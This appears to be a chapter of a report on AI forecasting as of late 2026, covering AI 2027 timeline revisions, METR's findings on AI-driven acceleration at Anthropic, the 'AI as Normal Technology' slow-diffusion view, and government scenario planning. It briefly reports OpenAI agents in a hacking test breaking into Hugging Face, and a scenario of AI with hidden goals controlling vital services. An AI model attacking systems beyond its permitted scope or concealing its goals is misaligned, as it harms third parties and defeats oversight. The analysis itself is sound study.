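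Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey whose respondents made some similar mistakes. They expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the AI companies by about half. The AI Futures Project helped to write the analysis, so it is not a fully independent check, but it suggests that the authors' errors were common.

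### Medians move later, then earlier

The authors' forecasts changed several times in the same period. Only rows in the table with the same milestone are directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
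| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the first large move back towards earlier dates. The August change was slight, and the November change was much larger. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030.

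Forecasters should respond to evidence, even if that means revising often. But a median that shifts later by four years and then earlier by several years within 20 months should not give anyone much confidence in its current value.

### The update of November 2026

Most of the November change came from a single investigation. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Either most of that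 gain was not turning into faster progress, or the staff were overestimating it.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, whereas the 1.7 covers all progress, including the part that comes from more chips. If half of ordinary progress comes from software, software research has to go 2.4 times as fast to raise the total to 1.7. This measure had lagged furthest behind the scenario in February but was now apparently ahead of it.

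The forecasters then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose worthwhile experiments | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
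| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

They concluded that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and called for an industry-wide pause.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use the same few months of data from one company. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4 per cent. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up means relying on the model's most extreme runs to predict what comes next. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs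 to match a lower estimate of 1.2 times for May, the predicted date moved later. They described their search for what had gone wrong in the model as highly preliminary.

Outsiders cannot check the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. The investigators wrote that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was contributing.

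### What other forecasters make of the evidence

Paul Christiano's scenarios of gradual failure had assumed no sudden takeover. According to HeadTopics' Japanese report of his interview, he now saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, citing METR's findings and hundreds of new mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such views outliers and reports that even people who fear extreme risks from AI mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

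The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less surprised than the forecasters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he noted that Anthropic had already published an estimate six weeks before METR's report, of at least 1.5 times. But he thought some people were now overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and warned against any plan that would fail if the crucial events came later.

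Larger panels give much later dates. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median AGI date of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The survey's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project thinks AI that beats the top experts at virtually every task may arrive before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding, so definitions do not explain the gap of more than twenty years. The survey came before METR's report, and the institute has said that recent test results suggest its typical expert underestimates progress.

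The most specific challenge to the November forecast comes from records of everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares time horizons on tests with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the time horizon in staff use was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after Naam adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates from test scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and the original *AI 2027* projection was more than 100 times as long.

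Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are skilled but new to the particular problem, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. Even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. Naam's more important finding is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or the trend in test scores implied.

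Naam also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. He argues that part of it was the company catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not growth in other inputs, such as staff and computing power for experiments.

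AI agents that can reliably do only short tasks could still speed up research. A researcher can give an agent dozens of ten-minute jobs a day, discard the failures and finish her project sooner. But an AI that replaced her would have to plan and carry out work lasting weeks. If the best systems inside AI companies still cannot reliably finish an hour's work by the end of 2027, the November forecast will have failed, unless the companies have deliberately slowed down.

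## The case that AI will spread slowly

*AI 2027* and the forecasts that followed it mostly concern events inside a few AI companies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think these events matter less than how long everyone else will take to put the technology to use. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people in control throughout.

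Their scenario has no dates or characters. It describes what they consider the median outcome, a world with far more capable AI in which more and more work consists of directing and checking it. Asked by the *AI 2027* team what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025, and decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial economy but would have wasted their time trying to predict computers. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that social effects are harder to foresee than technical progress. Kokotajlo's 2021 story, for example, was much more accurate about the technology than about its effects.

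### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example, a measure and some speed limits for each:

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
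| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps users | Unreliability and the awkward details of real jobs |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Changes to firms, laws and norms |

They argue that the later stages would still take time even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

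Products lag behind methods because a system that does well in tests often fails in use. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than twenty years. Each round had to happen on real roads, and safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor think the most consequential work resembles driving more than chess. Much of an organisation's knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, so AI may have to learn it separately in each firm.

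Safety concerns also slow adoption wherever mistakes are serious. The software company Epic supplied hospitals with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and swamped doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

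In less risky work, AI spreads only as fast as people change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The same estimate put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that having access to a tool is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day.

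Adaptation depends on organisations and laws. Suppose a city takes 100 days to approve a building, 20 for the architects' paperwork and 80 for inspections, objections and committee meetings. AI that did the paperwork instantly would cut the total only to 80 days. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find that AI speeds up steps that were not the bottleneck, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the bottleneck in place.

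### Forty years to electrify the factory

Their main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who wanted to explain why computers had done so little for productivity and found a precedent in the electric dynamo (David 1990). Light bulbs were available in 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by the early 1880s. Yet at the turn of the century, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Factories took roughly forty years to reach 50 per cent, according to Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*.

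The delay came largely from the layout of factories. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, with belts driving every machine at the same speed, so owners stacked the work on several floors around it. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines and gave workers more independence, which required new buildings, different training, and years of experimentation across many industries.

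If AI kept to this timetable, and ChatGPT's release in 2022 was the equivalent of the first generating stations, the full gains would arrive in the early 2060s. But one case is not enough to establish a timetable. David noted that computers had spread through business faster than dynamos did at a comparable stage. Krugman, writing in 2026, calls electrification a good example but gives equal weight to two other episodes. No radical new technology drove the great productivity boom after the Second World War. The boom that computers and the internet brought in the 1990s ended disappointingly early, so a slow start does not guarantee large gains later.

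The comparison with electric motors is weakest for AI that could do a person's whole job. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI system as adaptable as a good employee might join a firm much as a new recruit does and then help to reorganise it.

### Control without superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They count tools as part of human ability, so better forecasting software also makes human forecasters better. Chess is unusual because a computer's speed of calculation is decisive. Narayanan argues that other tasks have different limits. More computing power does not remove the limits on writing, and medical research depends on knowledge that nobody has yet.

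Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. The second is that the same will hold for persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never treated biology as the limit. But their definition of human ability includes the use of AI, so people can match any system by copying its answers. The relevant test for control is whether people still add anything to those answers.

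Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. A circuit breaker works whatever the trading programs are trying to do, as long as they cannot find a way around it. Critics of their essay doubt that such limits would hold for much more capable systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

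### Resilience or non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer investing in resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, over non-proliferation. Non-proliferation would keep dangerous AI in few hands, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. They gave their fullest reasons in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

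Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the techniques for building AI are well known. Rival states can match the best systems within months, and models that anyone can download are also only months behind. A government trying to stop the spread would therefore need ever stronger powers, such as the power to license each new model or limit where researchers travel. These rules would burden everybody to stop a few criminals. In an earlier dispute over encryption, the United States restricted exports of the software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

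Non-proliferation could also make a disaster more sudden. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, dangerous abilities would reach many people at once, in a society that had relied on keeping them scarce.

Resilience would help wherever an attack came from. When computer worms began to spread through the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at issuing fixes. The testing tools found flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could also use them for free, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. Jackson (2026), at RAND, argues separately in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core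 part of national AI strategy.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of jobs but not their account of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argues that new AI systems can have dangerous abilities that even their developers did not expect, which could justify banning some products. In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

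Defenders have to wait, which is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of resilience. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a small hospital has to find the money, hire somebody and test each repair on machines that patients depend on. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same constraints to delay AI's benefits. They also admit that the American government is bad at the patient, many-sided work that resilience requires. In their view, non-proliferation can provide a delay of a few months at most, but that could be valuable to a hospital with urgent repairs to make. They accept that good testing before a model's release could give defenders some of that time.

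Resilience is useful in many scenarios. Hospitals, for example, need protection from hackers whether AI advances slowly or quickly. Resilience helps much less in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, where humanity goes extinct and cannot recover. Anyone who relies mainly on resilience assumes that the early failures will be survivable.

### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team. In November, they published eleven points of agreement in Asterisk, under the title *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

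The statement uses "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI exists, both camps expect firms to hand tasks to AI gradually and most displaced workers to find other tasks. Both agree that the results would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They expect AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, but agree that it might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029, because real websites produce so many rare errors.

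They agreed that alignment was unsolved and that no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough technical expertise to follow the industry. They also agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, though they disagreed about whether AI research could produce an intelligence explosion.

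The main remaining disagreement is about how strong AGI would come about. The *AI 2027* team thinks that a company could develop it largely in-house by automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that it would require a long period of interaction with the outside world, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* similarly asks whether AGI can be developed in isolation from the real world. The answer depends largely on how many real-world attempts a system needs to learn a task. If it could learn to arrange complicated trips from 10 examples instead of 10,000, the need for real-world experience would slow it far less. Sarma and colleagues also list the speed of diffusion among the field's main disagreements.

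Some of the shared predictions soon looked less likely. When the statement appeared, the median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen, all later than in April, so they could agree that it would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Lifland and his co-forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with that agreement. Both camps had also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI produced hundreds of new mathematical results in 2026, which makes this doubtful. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits should matter least in mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory or patients.

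Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed the widespread feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they revised that view in September 2025. They now think the feeling has a real cause, because companies release each new ability to everybody at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use it, though most of the time they still decide not to.

### Testing the slow scenario in 2026

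Slow adoption so far is weaker evidence for the slow scenario than it seems, because the *AI 2027* team also expects it before strong AGI. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which asked the same question both times, the share using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, a figure cited in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). At that pace, half of firms would use AI by early 2031. This would be far quicker than the electrification of factories, but David's figures measure the share of power that was electric, while the survey counts a firm that uses AI only to draft advertisements the same as one that has reorganised itself around AI.

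Studies of programmers show that much of the gain from AI is lost before software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. The bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would produce this pattern, and would also help to explain why progress at Anthropic sped up far less than its staff felt their own productivity had. Even so, a modest speed-up that kept growing could be enough for the fast scenario.

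Revenue from AI has grown much faster than the number of firms using it. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times. That is only about 0.04 per cent of world output, so for now it is consistent with both slow and fast diffusion. If it kept doubling every eight months, the company would be taking in about $900 billion a year by August 2029, which would be hard to call slow diffusion.

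Accidents with AI agents count more directly against the slow scenario. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development, but these agents caused harm during testing, so the slow spread of AI through the economy did not protect against it. The attack suggests that control is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor had claimed, although stronger defences at Hugging Face might have stopped it.

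The table separates findings that fit both scenarios from those that would favour one of them:

| Finding | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| AI masters most existing benchmarks | Expected | Expected |
| Firms adopt AI gradually before strong AGI | Expected | Expected |
| AI revenue doubles within a year | Possible while the total is small | Expected |
| A general assistant runs everyday errands reliably | Much more than ten years away | Probably within ten years |
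| AI research keeps accelerating after AI takes over the coding | Outside bottlenecks should prevent it | Expected |

A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would still not show that AI could improve itself without limit. The last row matters most for that question, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

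## Scenario sets for governments and how to use them, 2023–2026

Officials have to set budgets and draft laws before anyone knows how quickly AI will change the world. Since 2023, governments, international bodies and think tanks have written sets of contrasting scenarios so that officials can check a plan against several futures instead of relying on one.

One of the earliest sets is the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The British government's scientific advisers wrote it quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 but did not publish it in full until April 2025. They chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and imagined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded those that made no sense, and experts voted to choose five of the remaining 13.

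A rewritten version, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), adds a sixth uncertainty, whether AI replaces workers or helps them. Its slowest story, "Slow Burn", also reflects higher expectations of AI. In it, AI writes nearly all computer code by 2030 and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, whereas in the slowest story of 2023, "AI Disappoints", AI improves only somewhat and investors look elsewhere. A department that tested a plan against the 2023 story would need to test it again.

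The main scenarios in *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), differ in whether automated research makes AI progress fast and whether one developer dominates. CFG started with 25 factors and kept the nine it thought mattered most to decisions and overlapped least. It also consulted 20 experts, none directly employed by industry, and revised the scenarios in response to some of their comments. CFG had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to war, but reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so the published scenario has both endings.

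*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, says this work contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review that several governments support. That review also describes everything from a slowdown to a dramatic acceleration by 2030 as plausible.

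| Set | Horizon | Uncertainties | Stories | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, first set | 2030 | Capability, ownership and access, safety, use, global cooperation | 5 | Test policies and plan towards a better future |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | The same five, slightly redrawn, and labour displacement | 5 | Give all departments a common baseline for testing policies |
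| Centre for Future Generations | 2029 to 2032, depending on the ending | Speed of progress and concentration of development | 5, each with two endings | Find policies that hold up in several futures |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 2030 | Pace of AI progress | 4, each with variations | Give a baseline for analysing AI's future effects |

The sets' writers agree that very different worlds are possible by 2030, but they did not reach this view independently. Hobbs and Docherty both contributed to CFG's project, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027*. CFG also used that scenario's estimates of computing power as an upper limit for its own.

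The British office and CFG both decline to give probabilities, but readers can tell which scenarios they consider less likely, though not by how much. CFG lists among its main lessons that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The office expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, whereas in its scenario "Open Frontier" many companies and countries compete at the top.

Scenario sets with precise dates also go out of date quickly. In CFG's "Plateau", progress has flattened by late 2026, but METR's investigators at Anthropic found at that time that it had accelerated. A plateau could still come later, so officials can keep the scenario and change its dates.

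### Testing a policy against five futures

The British stories leave out any new government action so that officials can add a policy and work out what would happen, which the office calls stress-testing. Suppose a department wants to give six months of paid retraining to anyone who loses a job to AI, and to fund it from income tax. The middle column of the table follows the 2026 set, and the last column gives the kind of judgement officials would have to make themselves.

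| Story | Jobs in 2030 | How the retraining scheme does |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI replaces mainly the most junior and routine work | It copes easily |
| Open Frontier | Technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers | It helps people find work, often at lower pay |
| Augmented Growth | Many new roles appear and unemployment stays stable | It works well |
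| Transformation Economy | Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones | It runs short of money as income tax revenue falls |
| Take-Off | Job losses are widespread, and AI systems with hidden goals control vital services | It solves neither problem |

The test shows that the scheme loses its funding just when most people need it, a fault that a single forecast might have hidden. Funding the scheme with a tax on company profits might also fail, because in "Transformation Economy" much of the profit goes abroad. The department might therefore decide to build up a reserve while employment is still high.

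The office also suggests working backwards from a future the government wants, and testing plans against sudden shocks. It used the first set of stories to identify three "low regret" aims: reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use AI safely, and working more closely with other countries. These aims would probably help in all five stories, but a minister cannot work out from the stories how much to spend on each.

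A test can find only the faults that its stories bring out. In the 2026 set, more capable AI generally leads to wider use. The office admits that law, culture or cost could keep use low even if AI became very capable, but none of the five stories describes this outcome, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The 2023 story "Unpredictable Advanced AI" does, with scores of 5 out of 5 for capability and 2 for use. A department that wants to prepare for slow diffusion may have to go back to that story or write a new one.

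### Why the experts disagree

Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND report of April 2026, start from the disagreements that make people expect different futures. They identify three:

| Disagreement | Case for rapid change | Case for slower change | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** can larger versions of current systems reach AGI? | Performance has improved predictably as computing power has grown | Current systems may lack causal reasoning, and good training text may run out by 2032 | Whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle truly new problems |
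| **Diffusion:** how soon would AGI change the economy? | AGI could help firms to adopt it | Laws, factories and organisations take time to change, and the public may resist | Perhaps only the arrival of much more capable systems |
| **Takeoff:** how fast would AI improve after reaching human level at key tasks? | AI could speed up AI research | Research may still run short of hardware, data or ideas | How much AI research AI does, and whether results come faster |

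Different combinations of takeoff and diffusion speed can pose different problems for governments. If takeoff is rapid and diffusion slow, a laboratory could develop a superhuman system while unemployment hardly changes, so ministers who relied on economic statistics would have no warning. If takeoff is gradual and diffusion rapid, firms might replace large numbers of workers with AI that is still well short of superhuman, and the labour ministry would face the first emergency.

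Evidence on diffusion is especially hard to interpret. In a field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work than colleagues without it on tasks within the model's abilities, but did worse on a task outside them. A study of the Danish labour market found very little effect up to early 2024. Both slow diffusion and the early years of a rapid change would produce these results, because firms often have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Sarma and colleagues therefore doubt that present adoption figures can show which is happening.

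They recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, and advise against building a policy around one date. One reason is that a minister cannot tell from a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of some event whether she could change that figure. Conditional forecasts are more useful to her. If forecasters put the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 at 12 per cent without compulsory testing and 8 per cent with it (invented figures), she can compare the reduction of four percentage points with the cost of the tests.

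RAND's report is also a small test of automated research, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the text from human outlines. The four human authors checked it over dozens of rounds and found false citations, confused concepts and claims stated with more certainty than their sources supported. They say they saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but acknowledge that several models might share a blind spot. They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Using AI companies' models to draft a report on AI progress fits awkwardly with that recommendation, even with careful human checking.

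### Deciding when to think again

A government that prepares for several futures needs to know when to change its plans. The RAND researchers suggest agreeing in advance on which events would trigger a change, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

That trigger is hard to apply because the result depends on what officials measure. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code in 2026, which would put AI past the halfway mark if officials counted lines of code, but it might be far short if they counted decisions about which experiments to run. Governments would have to choose the measure beforehand and persuade the companies to report it, which the companies may resist for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulation.

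Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that people expected to remain difficult for years, but no single achievement of this kind has changed policy dramatically. People argue about what each one means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee. A trip wire is therefore more useful if it commits officials to meet rather than to pass a law, since a required meeting can at least stop them from putting off the discussion indefinitely.

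Different policies should respond to different events. A model that can help design a dangerous virus is a security problem as soon as it exists, so governments need to test such models before companies release them. Help for workers can wait until job losses appear in the statistics, but only if unemployment insurance laws and training centres are already in place, because these take years to set up. Support for research and education should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

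Yearly reviews are probably too slow. The International AI Safety Report needed two extra updates in late 2025 because AI was advancing too fast for its annual schedule. RAND's April 2026 table of indicators lists FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, among the tests on which AI remained well below expert level. By September, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, a model had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the hardest FrontierMath set.

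Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready in time. They conclude that governments should start now with whatever they can do quickly.

### Practising decisions in tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, unlike a written stress test, other players respond to a policy, often in ways its designer did not expect. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, teams run governments and leading AI companies. In each round, the teams decide what to develop, what to regulate and whom to bargain with. Facilitators then work out the combined results and describe how the world has changed. After the game, the players discuss why events went as they did.

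Suppose the American team in such a game requires licences for large AI models. A company team threatens to move its research abroad, and a team playing a Gulf state offers the company cheap electricity. The Americans must then weaken the requirement, pay the company to stay or negotiate with the Gulf state. An official drafting the same law alone might never have considered the Gulf state's offer.

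RAND has also run exercises on AGI. In the 1990s it developed a format called "The Day After" for studying nuclear crises. Players respond to an emergency set some years ahead, then return to the present and discuss what their government should do now to prevent it or prepare for it. This last step produces a list of proposals, which officials can then check by slower methods.

There is little good evidence that players learn anything lasting. In 2024, the designers of Intelligence Rising described what they had seen in 43 games over four years, including races that made the world less stable and international agreements that came under strain. But the designers ran the game themselves and believed in its value. Players' conclusions may also come from the rules. For example, players may conclude that racing is dangerous because the designers made it dangerous in the game.

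A fair test would randomly assign similar officials to a game or a briefing of the same length, then months later ask both groups to find weaknesses in a policy they had not seen before. If the players found more, the game would have taught them something the briefing did not. Until somebody runs such a test, the strongest argument for these exercises is that they produce ideas, as they did for the *AI 2027* team.

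### Choosing a policy without agreed odds

After a stress test or a game, governments still have to choose a policy. One common argument is that they should prepare for early AGI because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues do not find this decisive, because hasty rules can keep small firms out of the market, hamper defensive uses of AI and discourage research whose benefits nobody will be able to measure.

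They favour what planners call robust policies, which do acceptably well across many scenarios even if they are not the best in any. Their examples include hiring technical experts, building the capacity to test AI systems, tracking AI progress and giving countries a place to coordinate. These would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050.

A government can look for a robust policy by comparing regrets. The regret of a policy in a given scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best policy for that scenario. Under the minimax regret rule, the government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the following invented example, a government can wait, prepare by training inspectors and strengthening its defences, or impose a strict pause on AI development. The numbers are losses, so lower is better.

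| Policy | AI progress reaches a plateau | Progress is steady | Progress is fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Prepare | 10 | 15 | 60 | 30 |
| Strict pause | 50 | 45 | 30 | 50 |

If progress is fast, the pause has the lowest loss, 30. Waiting has a loss of 100, so its regret is 70, and preparing has a loss of 60, so its regret is 30. If progress reaches a plateau, waiting has no loss and the pause has a regret of 50. Preparing is the preferred option because it has the smallest maximum regret, and this comparison doesn't require estimating how likely each scenario is.

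The result can change once people assign probabilities to the scenarios. If the government thinks the chances of a plateau, steady progress and fast progress are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the expected loss from preparing is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 60, or 16.5. The next table gives the other results, along with those for a government that expects fast progress.

| Chances of plateau, steady and fast progress | Wait | Prepare | Strict pause |
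|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 22 | **16.5** | 46.5 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 72 | 41.5 | **36.5** |

Preparing is the best choice under the first set of odds, and the pause is the best under the second. If the chance of steady progress stays at 30 per cent, the pause becomes the better choice once the chance of fast progress passes about 53 per cent. Two ministers who agree on every number in the first table could still disagree about the policy if only one of them finds the November forecast for *AI 2027*'s milestones convincing.

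Minimax regret avoids this argument, but adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the others it selects. Suppose that an adviser adds a fourth option, closing every large data centre, with losses of 90, 70 and 0. Its largest regret is 90, so the rule would never select it. But it lowers the smallest possible loss under fast progress from 30 to 0, which raises the largest regret of preparing to 60. The largest regret of the pause is still 50, so the government switches to the pause. An adviser who wanted a pause could exploit this.

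The losses depend partly on moral judgements. A loss of 60 for preparing in the fast scenario suggests a serious but survivable failure. Someone who thinks the failure could kill everyone would enter a much larger number for both waiting and preparing. If both losses were above 360, the pause would have the lowest expected loss even on the first set of odds, which gives fast progress only a 10 per cent chance. Someone waiting for a cure that AI might discover could have equally good reason to raise the losses from a pause.

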